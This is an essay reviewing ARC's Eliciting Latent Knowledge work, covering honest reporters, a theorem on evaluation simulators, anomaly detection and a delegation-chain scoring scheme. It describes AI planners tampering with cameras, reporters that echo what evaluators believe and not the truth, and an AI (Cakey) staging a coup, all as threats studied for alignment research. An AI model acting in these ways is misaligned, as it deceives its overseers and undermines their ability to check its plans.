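# Optimizing for outcomes that pass only clear-cut human checks: does narrow elicitation of AI knowledge still suffice for safety?

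## An honest reporter and a planner that searches for high scores

Suppose people could ask an AI clear-cut factual questions about any plan it proposes, such as whether everyone is still alive afterwards or whether the cameras show what is really happening. Suppose also that they could count on honest answers. Would that let them safely direct a system far more capable than they are? Or would a powerful search for plans with good answers find bad plans that still pass every question?

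The question belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave a hopeful answer in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical alignment group. Most of their text is about the prior problem of getting honest answers at all. They call this eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means training an AI to report what it knows about the world, including what humans cannot see. They argue only in an appendix that honest answers to clear-cut questions may be enough for safety, roughly because people who stay safe can work out the harder questions later.

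### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is a building built to protect a diamond. A camera films the room, and the building has many actuators that, in the right combination, can stop even a very sophisticated robbery. The owner doesn't know how to operate them, so he leaves the controls to an AI and watches the video.

That AI contains a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs a video of what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. Humans rate how good some of these predicted videos look, and another model learns to imitate their ratings so it can score any predicted video. A *planner* then searches many candidate sequences for one with a high score, and the vault carries it out. Humans don't have to understand the chosen sequence for this to work, and it is often too complex for them to understand.

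The score depends only on the video, so a sequence that keeps the diamond on its pedestal scores the same as one that swaps in a convincing fake or feeds the camera a picture of a safe diamond. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues dislike relying on them because sophisticated enough plans may get around any set of sensors, and because an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is already in a bad position.

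If the predictor correctly forecasts that the video will still show a diamond after a thief has come and gone, its computation must account for the tampering somewhere, or the forecast would have failed. The predictor therefore has information about the theft that the video doesn't show. To get at this information, ARC adds a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. In a neural network, the reporter would be a second output that shares all the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening. The owner asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the answer is no, the owner rejects the plan without needing to learn how the theft would have worked.

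Adding a reporter doesn't change the planner, which still searches for the highest score. The score now depends on the reporter's answers as well as the picture.

### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases. Developers let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy enough for a human to spot, and train the reporter to match the humans' answers. They then hope it will keep answering correctly when the plans get too complicated for humans to follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible on its face, but they also describe how it could go wrong.

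ARC imagines that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a graph of variables in which arrows mark what depends on what, and that humans reason with a different one. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human has one for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The honest reporter, which ARC calls the *direct translator*, takes the predictor's conclusions, goes through the points until it finds the diamond, and sets the human's variable accordingly. The *human simulator* works out what a human who had watched the actions and the video would believe, ignoring the predictor's conclusions about the diamond.

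As long as the humans in the training set are right, the two give the same answers and get the same loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce. Their answers differ only when a plan fools the viewer.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) describes two worlds with exactly the same video, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers yes in both worlds, while the direct translator answers yes only where the diamond is safe. A planner that relies on the human simulator's answers again ends up fooling the viewer.

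Better training data might separate them. ARC tests ideas like this in a game where a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a possible case in which it fails. The builder might have a trusted human stage subtle tampering and then label the results, since the person who planned a trick knows more about it than the people watching. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a better-informed human, one who checks for every trick a human could have devised. If the builder gives the humans AI assistants to widen their understanding, the breaker responds with a reporter that simulates the humans with their assistants.

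Penalising complexity favours the human simulator over the translator once the predictor is large enough. The simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, but that model stays the same size however large the predictor gets. The translator only needs something like a dictionary, which is smaller than the human model for a small predictor but grows with the predictor and eventually becomes larger.

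In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals, paid out $274,000, and published counterexamples to the main families of proposals. Sam Marks, for example, proposed penalising reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's state has barely changed. In the entry's example, a thief puts up a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames and the video shows nothing odd. The translator's answers hardly change from one attempt to the next, but the simulator's flip at the first attempt that the camera misses. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as a set of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the stored text but completely changes what it describes, so an honest translator's answers would jump as well.

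### What the reporter has to guarantee

Christiano and colleagues set three requirements for a solution. The AI with a reporter attached should run in about the same time as the original and do about as well at the original task. The third requirement, which is the one that matters here, is that it must never answer a question Q with an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer A′.

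This guarantee is modest. If the predictor is mistaken, an honest answer will be false. The reporter doesn't have to volunteer anything or explain events for which people have no concepts. Where no answer is clearly better than another, the guarantee doesn't restrict what the reporter says.

ARC has no formal definition of "knows" and judges each case separately. To show that a reporter has failed, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question (for example, because it can predict how people would use the words in all sorts of hypothetical situations), that its answer is plainly wrong about something concrete, and that it knows the answer is wrong. The best evidence that it knows is that it correctly predicts the observable effects of an event while denying that the event happened. All three conditions are easily met when a predictor forecasts a normal-looking video *because*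 it expects the vault to install a fake diamond, but its reporter says the diamond is still there.

One of ARC's examples shows which omissions the guarantee allows. Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says 7, because tiny machines in his brain have nudged a neuron. The reporter may attribute the 7 to chance, since people had no better explanation for it. Alice then asks for the capital of France, and a machine that has replaced part of Bob's brain makes him say "Paris". People would explain this answer by saying that Bob learned it and is telling her. A reporter that gives this false explanation fails to meet the guarantee.

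A *determinate check* is a question that people use to accept or reject a plan and that has a clear yes or no answer in the case at hand. Suppose you leave your chair for a minute and someone replaces it with an identical one. If you ask whether the same chair has been there the whole time, untouched, the answer is no, even if the replacement involved physics you have never heard of. An *ambiguous verdict* is a report that human concepts give no clear answer in a case. If the owners of a wooden ship replace its planks over many years until none of the original ones remain, a person could know the history of every plank and still have no definite answer to whether it is the same ship.

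Whether a check has a clear answer depends on the case as well as the wording. "Is the diamond in the room?" has a clear answer if a thief pockets the diamond and leaves a fake, but not if someone spends years replacing its carbon atoms with new ones. In some unclear cases, people can ask a different question that does have a clear answer. When an AI builds a strawberry from scratch, Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the result counts as a strawberry, but people can ask whether it came from a strawberry plant, and it certainly didn't.

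The comments under *ARC's first technical report*, the post in which Alignment Research Center announced the work, contain an early disagreement about how often such border cases would turn up. Xu held that questions about whether a diamond is present still have answers however alien the world becomes, and suggested treating this as an empirical claim about diamonds. Christiano conceded that ARC had no precise definition of "no ambiguity", though he thought clear examples were easy to construct. Charlie Steiner, a commenter, was less comfortable. He wrote that people's judgments depend on the details of how they model the world, and that any optimization pressure towards cases where those details matter will cause trouble. On this view, a question that is clear in ordinary life can become ambiguous in the unusual cases that a search happens to favour.

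### How secure is the assumption of honesty?

From here on, this report assumes for the sake of argument that the reporter is honest. The dispute over clear-cut questions is about what honest reports leave out, so it would remain even if ELK were solved perfectly. Relying on honesty in practice would be unsafe, because nobody has such a solution. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants one that works in the worst case, meaning however training shapes the model's internals. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that this is possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. A later review posted under ARC's announcement still describes the problem as open. ARC never ruled out that ordinary training might produce honest reporters without a worst-case guarantee.

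*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) has since formalized part of ARC's worry as a theorem. It describes the AI's surroundings as a graph of variables. The AI observes some of these and gives an answer D to a question about a variable Y that its developers can't observe. An evaluator makes its own best guess E about Y, and during training the AI gets a reward of 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. An answer counts as honest if it is the value of Y that the AI's own model rates most probable. An AI that answers with the evaluator's guess instead is an "evaluation simulator", which is the same as ARC's human simulator except that the evaluator need not be human.

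If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, then every AI that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator. The intuition is that an honest AI would lose reward wherever it could foresee the evaluator's mistakes. This result has technical conditions, including that the AI's answer affects nothing in the environment except its own reward. The main theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but is wrong in at least one situation outside it. Even then, a training method that doesn't favor any particular one of the AIs that perform optimally in training may still output the simulator.

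The proof is that "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator believes" lead to the same behaviour everywhere in training, so an AI that always says what the evaluator believes performs optimally there. A training method that is indifferent between the two rules may therefore produce this AI, which will repeat the evaluator's error outside training.

Nearly all the weight rests on the word "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two AIs if it may output either one, "for all the developers know". Put that in and the conclusion is not far away: if developers can't exclude the simulator, they can't be certain of honesty. Real training has leanings of its own, and methods that judge an AI purely by its answers can still arrive at some internal solutions more readily than others. If those leanings reliably favoured direct translators, and developers had grounds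 for believing so, the theorem wouldn't apply. The abstract puts the result more broadly, as the absence of any feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour and yields an honest agent with certainty. I would be read too strongly if taken as a forecast

 of what training will produce, because the proof establishes a possibility and attaches no probability to it.

The paper also assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. ARC regarded the mismatch between an AI's concepts and human ones as a crucial part of ELK, and Friedl and colleagues explicitly set it aside. This makes their result stronger in one respect, since the simulator can appear even when the AI and humans share the same concepts. But it leaves open what honesty would mean for a question about something with no counterpart in the AI's model, a problem they raise themselves. They also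 consider only questions about the value of a variable, and an honest answer is a single best guess with no probability attached.

The result about learnable mistakes may be more worrying in practice, because human raters do err in predictable ways. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising only those answers that a human is confident are wrong, and training an AI critic to point out how the human might be mistaken. They also expect that if a reporter can learn honesty from 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should do no harm, though they suspect the hard cases will need far more data.

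Training that looks inside the model remains an open possibility. In 2021, Christiano and his co-authors thought that information beyond behaviour seemed necessary, since many reporters do equally well in training and some of them go wrong later. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods, which try to read a model's beliefs from its internal workings. Such feedback could make training favour the honest reporter, and their theorem doesn't rule that out.

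## The case that clear-cut questions are enough

If the AI answers honestly, the owner of the SmartVault can find out whether a plan will leave his diamond in place. But people who hand more important decisions to an AI want a good future, and "is this future good?" is far from clear-cut. Sometimes nobody today could answer it even if they knew every fact. Christiano and colleagues give the example of deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally, which might take concepts that people don't have yet.

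Their way around this is to treat people like the diamond, as something for the AI to keep safe. ARC calls getting honest answers to clear-cut questions alone *narrow elicitation*, and its appendix on the subject makes the argument in a few sentences. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. People don't have to decide today what the long-run future should contain. Their later, wiser selves can decide, provided those selves exist and are free to think.
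2. What an AI has to protect in the meantime is people's safety and their room to grow.
3. In a world that is going well, whether people are safe is never a borderline question. They are alive, healthy and happy in the ordinary sense of the words.
4. If it becomes unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has therefore already gone wrong. People can reject the plan for that reason alone, so nobody needs the AI to answer correctly in the unclear case.
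5. Where the answer is clear and the predictor knows it, an honest reporter gives it.

If all five hold, people can reject any plan that the predictor expects to endanger them, and they don't have to ask whether a future is good. Christiano and colleagues think there is "a good chance" that this is enough to deploy powerful AI safely.

Postponing only helps if two assumptions that ARC lists are true. The first is that people can live with an AI that mostly looks after the basics while they make up their minds. The second is that looking after the basics doesn't stop the AI from gathering the resources people will want later. If it does, they may end up too weak to act on whatever they decide.

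### An unclear answer counts against the plan

Suppose a plan ends with a scan of Alice's brain and a program that talks like her. Philosophers could argue for years about whether Alice is alive, but steps 3 and 4 let people avoid the question by rejecting the plan and asking for an ordinary one, where Alice eats breakfast, goes to work, and is clearly alive. If scanning turns out to be wonderful, a wiser Alice can choose it later. The argument can rely on such crude questions because rejecting a good plan only causes some delay, while accepting a bad one might kill Alice.

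This approach can work even if parts of the world stop being ordinary. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, Xu wrote that the world may get strange much faster than people can follow. He hoped to use the clarity of narrow questions to give AIs an incentive to keep people's surroundings understandable while those people think. Christiano added that clarity applies to particular questions rather than to whole states of the world. If one room is normal and another is bizarre, questions about the normal room are still easy, though he granted that real cases would be more mixed up.

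Step 4 can fail because the reporter's guarantee doesn't cover unclear cases. A reporter may answer yes when someone asks whether the scanned Alice is alive, since nothing obliges it to admit that the question has no clear answer. If it doesn't admit this, people get the warning only by asking a question that does have a clear answer, such as whether Alice's heart is still beating. Step 3 is therefore not enough as it stands. Whenever events lead to an unclear case, some question must have a clear and unfavourable answer, and people must ask it. ARC's candidate for that question is why things look the way they do.

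### Asking why the picture looks right

Most pictures of healthy people have a simple explanation. The AI met their needs, they went on with their lives, and working cameras recorded them.

Christiano and colleagues list other scenarios that would produce the same picture. The recording may not come from the camera, or the camera's light detectors may have failed. The camera may work perfectly but point at a moving picture of a person. It may be filming automata that look human, or actors who have learned to look happy. Or the original people may be there, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. The scenarios progress from problems with the recording to interference in people's brains, which a better camera would not reveal.

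An honest reporter has to tell the simple story apart from all of these, but it doesn't have to explain what happened instead. If kidnappers have replaced your neighbour with a double, ARC would accept a reporter that put the resemblance down to chance, as long as it didn't say that this was the same person, little changed since yesterday. You would still learn a lot from that answer, because it would mean that the person is a stranger and that the reporter can offer only chance as the reason they look just like your neighbour.

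ARC expects the two kinds of story to be distinguishable because the fakes take deliberate effort. A moving picture could show almost anything, so it will show people going about their normal business only if someone worked hard to make it. Neurons under outside control could produce all sorts of behaviour, and the result resembles Bob only because someone is using them to impersonate him. Healthy people look healthy without anyone arranging it. So people only need to recognise one ordinary story and treat everything else as suspect, without listing every possible trick in advance.

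The same remark is also a reason to worry. Fakes hardly ever happen by accident, but a planner that searches for pictures people like is well placed to produce them. Safety then depends on someone asking the reporter about the picture and on the reporter's answer.

In November 2022 Christiano turned the test into a research programme. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from a set of cases in which the diamond actually stayed in the vault. Researchers look for an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera in those cases, for instance that light keeps bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. They then check whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast in a new case. The explanation fails if a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, because the picture then stays the same only because he copied the diamond. It also fails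 if he tampers with the camera so that it no longer captures that light.

Even an atom-for-atom replica fails the check. A diamond's atoms normally keep their arrangement because small disturbances can't dislodge them. Swapping in a replica is an enormous disturbance, and the arrangement is the same afterwards only because of careful engineering. The diamond plainly didn't stay there in the usual way, even if people might argue about whether it's the same diamond. Christiano suggests it's plausible to define "nobody stole the diamond" as the diamond continuing to appear for the normal reason.

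The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no adequate definition of "explanation" at the time, and Christiano saw a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible. This is a problem for building an honest reporter, but it matters less for deciding what to ask one. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes the approach as relying only on tampering being "weird", meaning conceptually distinct from whatever normally produces the prediction.

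People often want unusual things from an AI, though. When Christiano posted the text on the AI Alignment Forum, a commenter, Vaniver, brought up a new cancer cure. No patient has recovered that way before, so there is no normal reason for the recovery to compare it with. Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but doesn't have to stay healthy for the normal reason.

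I think this is the right reply, and it narrows the test.

 

The check now covers only the last part of the history, from the person being well to the picture that shows it. The AI is free to bring health about by strange means, because a check that covered the means too would rule out every invention. But someone then has to decide where being well ends and looking well begins, which would be hard for a treatment that works inside the brain. Christiano had a possible strategy for such cases, though he was less confident in it than in the general direction of the research.

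Commenting on paulfchristiano's post, Charlie Steiner suggested a film about a heist in which the thief never touches the vault. The thief copies the diamond, then forges evidence that he swapped the two and that the owner covered it up. This ruins the owner's reputation and convinces the public that the thief has the real diamond, so he can sell his copy for a fortune. The real diamond stays on its pedestal the whole time, for the normal reason. For questions about the vault, this is a *check-passing outcome*, meaning that every determinate check comes back favourable whether or not the outcome is good. An honest reporter would confirm the forgery to anyone who asked about it, but the owner would have to think of asking, and a list of questions about diamonds and cameras wouldn't prompt him to.

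### What the reporter may call chance

ARC lets the reporter attribute Bob's 7 to chance because people don't understand the detailed chemistry of neurons and already treat its effects as noise. The same reasoning applies to tiny machines that people don't understand. The reporter could just as well answer "something beyond my ken" instead of "chance".

This seems to conflict with the list of fakes, which includes controlled neurons among the things the reporter has to detect. The deciding factor is whether the machines have displaced an explanation that people actually had, as they did with "Paris" but not with the 7.

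ARC knows that this leaves a gap. Influences that affect only choices people regard as arbitrary could still steer a life over many years, and the reporter could describe each of them as chance. If asked directly about machines in Bob's head, the reporter would honestly say yes wherever the word "machine" clearly fits, so the gap is largest for influences that nobody has a word for. Christiano and colleagues leave these to a separate proposal about manipulation.

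In the chair case, an AI describes the world as constantly changing fundamental fields, with no lasting objects. If nobody has touched the chair and you ask whether it is the one you sat on a minute ago, the AI should still say yes. You use "the same chair" to explain why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05, and the AI has to answer in your terms, whatever its own are.

Now suppose someone swaps the chair for a lookalike one tiny piece at a time between 7:05 and 7:06. Whether it's still the same chair is debatable, and the reporter may leave that open. But it still can't say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. The old ship with its replaced planks looks the same because people who repair ships tend to choose similar parts. ARC doesn't much care whether it's the same ship, as long as the reporter keeps these explanations apart.

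One question about the strawberry's origins may not be enough, because an AI that can build a strawberry from scratch can also build a plant with the right DNA and pick the fruit from that. Whether the plant is a strawberry plant is then as unclear as the original question. But people can go on to ask whether the plant grew from a seed, whether the seed came from another plant, and so on. An ordinary strawberry's history eventually reaches a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange and was clearly a strawberry plant, which a manufactured strawberry's history never does.

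Christiano and colleagues contrast this with training a system to recognise which patterns of atoms count as strawberries. Such a classifier has to decide cases on which people have no settled view. Tracing the history takes the question back to a time when people did have a settled view. ARC hopes to judge in a similar way whether people's reflection is working properly. This is the most ambitious use of the test, because a person's values can change a great deal through ordinary steps.

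The method will also flag harmless things. The manufactured strawberry may be delicious, but it fails if you wanted one from a plant. For a system meant to keep people safe while they think, false alarms are better than missed dangers, but someone who wants the AI to cure diseases or build new things will encounter them often.

Clear-cut questions can work even when the concepts behind them are mistaken. ARC imagines people who blame the flu on miasma, or bad air, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should agree that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern people use the word to describe. If a terrorist used the guest list to poison everyone, the AI should say that miasma wasn't the cause. ARC wouldn't count a wrong answer here as a clear failure, because the idea of miasma is too vague to support definite claims. But this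 means that whether a question is clear-cut depends on how good people's concepts are, and some of today's concepts may be no better than miasma.

### Three different claims

Christiano and colleagues say several things about what narrow questions can do, and some of them are much bolder than others.

The most cautious argument is that it makes sense for research to start with narrow questions, even if someone eventually has to solve a harder problem. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* makes this argument and advises most readers to focus on it. Every method examined there failed on plain cases such as a stolen diamond, so there was no need to argue about less clear ones such as the strawberries. Someone who expects a strong optimizer to get around any list of clear-cut questions can still accept this argument.

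A stronger claim, and the one the five steps support most directly, is that honest answers to narrow questions would keep people safe for a time. On this view, ELK is a stopgap. The reporter doesn't specify what the AI should value, but it lets people block the disasters they would recognise until they have solved alignment in some other way. How long this keeps people safe depends partly on *optimization pressure*, meaning how strongly the search favours higher-scoring plans over typical ones. If the AI mostly proposes plans that people might have thought of themselves, few of them will happen to be harmful in ways the questions miss.

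A long period without problems wouldn't prove that the questions were good enough. The Alignment Research Center describes how people who keep improving and hardening their measurements can end up with AI systems that work well for a long time and then abruptly disempower humanity. These systems tamper with sensors, and an honest reporter would reveal the tampering. A gap in the list of questions could similarly stay hidden until some search became strong enough to find it.

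The boldest claim appears in the main text of *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which says that even the narrowest questions may be enough to define "an acceptable utility function even for a very general and powerful AI". A utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes, and an AI that adopts it tries to make that number as high as possible.

ARC illustrates the hope with an AI called Cakey, which is rewarded in training for how delicious its cakes are, on a scale from 1 to 10. Once Cakey is capable enough, it stages a coup and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 forever. ARC would like to obtain Cakey's skills without training an AI that pursues high cake ratings. Roughly, developers would search for instructions that let people with AI assistants bake as well as Cakey. Some of the most useful instructions would be opaque, such as a physics simulation that nobody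 understands. A solution to ELK would translate the simulation's contents into terms like "people" and "alive". The assisted people would then score predicted futures, and a new AI would train on their scores.

Christiano and colleagues expect people scoring each future to need only "very mundane and unambiguous facts" about it. Those facts alone don't determine a score, so ARC adds a procedure in which people judge whom they would trust to decide next. The bold claim depends on that procedure as well as the five steps. The claim also concerns only the goal. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that an AI trained on a perfect score might behave well in training and then seek power after deployment.

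They hedge this claim more heavily than the others. They call the ideas "still rough", expect their picture to change, and offer the utility function to illustrate why narrow answers might suffice, without insisting that it is precise or even desirable. It would be unfair to judge it as a finished proposal. But they do say they hope to construct reward signals they would be happy for AIs to actually maximize, and a filter for catching recognisable disasters doesn't have to meet that standard.

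One would expect maximizing a score to produce a *Goodhart effect*, the weakening of the link between a measure and what it stands for once someone optimizes the measure. Christiano and colleagues list Goodharting among the problems they are not working on, along with the search for milder forms of optimization. They expect some of these problems to come up on the way to solving ELK and think they will be easier to handle in a concrete situation. That is a sensible way to order research, and it does not weaken the cautious claim. The bold claim is more vulnerable, because it invites the strongest possible search for futures that score well on people's answers. Apart from the proposal about manipulation, ARC offers little analysis of what such a search would find.

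## Scoring plans by whom people would trust to decide next

Scoring a plan by the number of checks it passes would be the crudest way to use honest answers, and Christiano and colleagues don't propose it. Many plans would keep Alice alive and leave the cameras alone, so a planner looking for the highest total couldn't choose between them. The AI would also keep optimizing for a list of checks that people wrote before they knew better.

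The online discussion *How is ARC planning to use ELK* briefly describes what ARC wants instead. People grade the AI's proposed actions by how much they like them, using ELK to learn things about the consequences that they would otherwise miss. This works for an action like locking a vault, but it works poorly for one whose main effects arrive in two hundred years, in a world full of things nobody has a word for yet.

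For those cases, ARC's appendix sketches a *delegation score*, in which people judge which possible future person they would trust to decide next, that person does the same, and so on. The appendix calls this approach "indirect normativity", which means giving an AI its goal by specifying a process for working out what is good, without describing what is good directly.

### One day at a time

Alice can look at a prediction of herself 24 hours from now and tell whether the day went well, even though she can't say what the year 2300 should look like. An honest reporter can answer clear-cut questions about that day, such as whether she ate and whether anyone shot her.

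In ARC's example, the AI is deciding whether to lock a door. Suppose tomorrow's Alice gets all her meals if the AI locks it and misses one if it doesn't. Today's Alice compares these two possible future selves and says which one she would rather have make the next decision. Presumably she picks the one who got all her meals. She judges only by what happened to each one and how much she likes it, without trying to work out the long-run effects of locking doors.

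Alice will normally choose a near-future version of herself, because she trusts people who are a lot like her. She can choose someone else, for instance if she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely, though Christiano and colleagues add that she might want to think longer first.

The AI is considering many possible worlds, and Alice picks her favourite person, H1, from all of them. H1 then picks a favourite, H2, from the same worlds, H2 picks H3, and so on for a long time. The AI takes the action it predicts the last delegate would like best.

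None of the delegates exists yet, so from the second choice onwards the AI has to predict what each one would say. People use the reporter to confirm that the delegates really are as they appear. Each step is small enough for the person taking it to understand, but together the steps let Alice defer to someone who understands things she doesn't. Eventually the delegates have learned enough to hold opinions about the far future.

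In this simplified version, the whole chain of delegates is chosen before anyone judges the world. ARC would ideally have every delegate judge both the world and the next delegate, refining both judgments as the process repeats. Two AIs could also help Alice compare candidates by debating which one deserves her trust, and each AI would have to support its predictions with answers from the reporter.

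In practice, Alice can't choose a definite person, because nobody can predict tomorrow that exactly, so she has to choose a probability distribution over people. A delegate may also end up in a bad situation, such as having an AI that can't get her any food for the night, and wish the AI had acted differently last week. ARC wants today's AI to take that regret into account, but admits that this makes the scheme considerably more complex.

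ARC isn't sure it's reasonable to ask an AI questions like "what would Alice say next week if you did one thing now and another thing later?" It hopes so because anything planning far ahead must consider such questions at least implicitly. Assuming that the reporter is honest doesn't help much, because the predictor may not know what one hypothetical person would think of another.

### What the planner is rewarded for

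According to Christiano and colleagues, the AI needs to know almost nothing about what future people will want. Nobody expects it to forecast the political opinions of the five-thousandth delegate, but it can work out that people won't want to be dead or powerless. The planner therefore scores well by keeping people safe, gaining influence on their behalf, and keeping options open until they have decided how to use that influence. ARC calls the influence "flexible" because people can later use it however they choose.

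According to an ARC-side reply in *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, people should also decide for themselves how and when AI enters their moral thinking, rather than have the choice forced on them by pressure to deploy a system and stay competitive.

Rewarding influence answers a simple version of the worry about checklists. Two plans can pass the same checks and still get very different delegation scores, because one leaves Alice's successors with resources and the other with nothing. But there is no obvious point at which the AI has enough influence, and a planner might sacrifice valuable things that nobody asks about to get more.

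Christiano and colleagues list four assumptions that the proposal needs:

1. It is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while the AI carries out complicated plans to gain influence.
2. Postponing works, in that people are content with AI that handles the basics by today's moral standards, and this leaves it free to gather resources.
3. The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what future people will say, at least as complex as the reasoning in ARC's own text.
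4. The people involved are basically reasonable and can follow reasoning of that kind too.

The third looks the safest, given how capable the AI is supposed to be. The fourth is less certain than it sounds. A commenter in the same discussion asked what happens when the process satisfies desires that people have but wish they didn't, and pointed out that some people truly want to hurt others to get ahead. Nothing in the chain removes such desires, since someone who likes being cruel may well trust a cruel successor.

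ARC describes the scheme for a single human, but expects the discussion to apply almost word for word to a firm, a group of friends or a bureaucracy. People disagree about whether a bureaucracy counts as basically reasonable.

### Copying whatever the rival does

The first two assumptions are roughly what Christiano has called *strategy-stealing*. Suppose an unaligned AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips. It will first need money, computers and allies. An AI working for Alice can seek the same things by the same methods and let her decide how to use them. If that works, people lose nothing by not yet knowing what they want.

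ARC also uses this parallel to argue that the AI can handle the long chain of delegates. An unaligned AI has to reason about gathering resources for future copies of itself, which will gather more resources for further copies. Alice's AI has a similar problem, with people in place of some of the copies. Its only extra work is to understand what Alice means by "safe" and how she would like to change. If no AI can gain long-term influence, Alice's AI doesn't need to try and can focus on the near future.

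In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), Joe Carlsmith discusses ways copying might fail. His most vivid example is a value system he compares to locusts. A paperclip maximizer wants to save resources for paperclips, but a locust only wants to consume and spread as fast as possible. It might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something couldn't copy that without giving up their reason for going there.

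They couldn't negotiate either. Carlsmith notes that in an ordinary arms race, both sides would rather spend less on weapons, so both would gain from an agreement, but the locust *likes* burning galaxies. He doesn't claim that locusts would win. That depends on the physics of space colonization, and he says he is no expert on that.

Some of his less exotic cases come closer to ARC's proposal. Good values may require protecting frail biological humans, which gives an opponent something to attack. Some values may be easier to talk people into than others. An agent that doesn't stop to reflect may move faster, even if it makes mistakes by its own standards. Alice's AI has all of these problems because its job is to keep her alive and wait while she thinks.

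Even a small handicap can matter. If the rival's resources grow by 10% a year and those of Alice's AI by 9%, a rival that starts level will have about two and a half times as much after a century. Carlsmith stresses that solving alignment doesn't remove this kind of handicap, because it comes from what the AI values and would remain even if giving an AI those values took no effort. The classic remedy he describes is to prevent or constrain the competition, which may be a good idea but is a job for governments as much as for a scoring rule.

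### Why people don't grade their own world

Since future people are better placed to understand the future, why not skip the chain and ask them how things turned out?

But the AI could then raise its score by changing the people. Making money in a competitive economy is hard, and producing an Alice who is delighted with whatever she gets may be much easier. If that Alice grades her own world, she gives it top marks. The reporter could be honest throughout, because Alice really is delighted.

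To block this, Christiano and colleagues separate the person who judges a world from the people who live in it. Suppose the AI is comparing world A, where it has built up savings for Alice, with world B, where it has spent them and made her easy to please. The Alice from world A judges world B. She asks today's AI what it predicts will happen there, just as the owner of the SmartVault asks about a proposed plan, and learns that the money is gone. The other Alice may be happy about this, but her happiness affects the grade only if the judge chooses to trust her opinion.

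ARC describes this as a special case of "decoupled" reinforcement learning, a method Everitt proposed in 2018 in which feedback on a situation can come from outside it.

This is a good fix for the trick it is aimed at, but it has drawbacks, some of which ARC acknowledges. The judge may want different things from anyone in the world she is judging. She may also find that world so strange that she has to rely on the opinions of the people living there, which makes the trick possible again. And if she realises that her verdict helps decide which world comes about, she has a reason to favour her own.

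The separation also doesn't protect the judge herself. An AI that can't gain by altering the Alice in world B might still gain by altering the one in world A. ARC's defence against that is a separate argument about how rare such manipulation is.

### Thousands of handovers

A chain of delegates can also go wrong without anybody cheating. Each person chooses a successor, and one bad choice may spoil everything after it, because the wrong person then chooses the next successor.

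Suppose each daily handover has a 0.01% chance of going badly wrong, a risk most people would happily accept for a decision about tomorrow. Ten years contain about 3,650 handovers. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad handover in that time is 1 − 0.9999^3,650, or about 31%. Over a century it is about 97%.

These figures depend heavily on their assumptions. To bring the ten-year risk down to 1%, the daily risk would have to be about one in 360,000. If errors cluster instead of being independent, so that a few people make most of the bad choices and everyone else makes almost none, the same daily average gives a lower total. If later delegates correct nine out of ten bad handovers, the ten-year figure drops to about 4%, but that rate is optimistic because the person who would have to notice the mistake was chosen as a result of it.

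Longer steps would mean fewer handovers, but Alice knows much less about who she'd trust in ten years than about who she'd trust tomorrow.

ARC sees the problem and isn't very troubled by it. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already make choices every day that affect who they will be the next day, and then rely on that person to carry on sensibly. They call this a "bucket brigade", after the line of people who pass buckets of water to a fire. They consider the risk "essentially inevitable" and think people with an AI can be just as cautious about how they grow and change as people without one. If future generations can't work out what to do, even with all the tools they'll be able to build, ARC thinks there was never much hope of anyone doing it.

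This works as a reply to the arithmetic. Thirty-one percent is alarming, but it would be just as alarming for a person with no AI and the same error rate, and nobody proposes to stop people from living another day because of it. ARC claims only that the question is about the same as it was before, not that the chain ends well.

This may be a different question, though. In ordinary life, Alice's tomorrow depends on the weather, her colleagues and whether the bus arrives. Hardly any of this happens *because* it will produce an Alice whom today's Alice would approve of. ARC's procedure searches every world the AI is considering and picks the one she rates highest. The 0.01% describes mistakes that arise by chance, and a search for the highest score can find mistakes that chance would almost never produce.

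Suppose the AI considers 10,000 possible versions of tomorrow's Alice, each with a 0.01% chance of being someone who will choose badly. If this flaw is unrelated to how good a delegate she seems to today's Alice, then the daily risk from choosing today's Alice's favourite stays at 0.01%.

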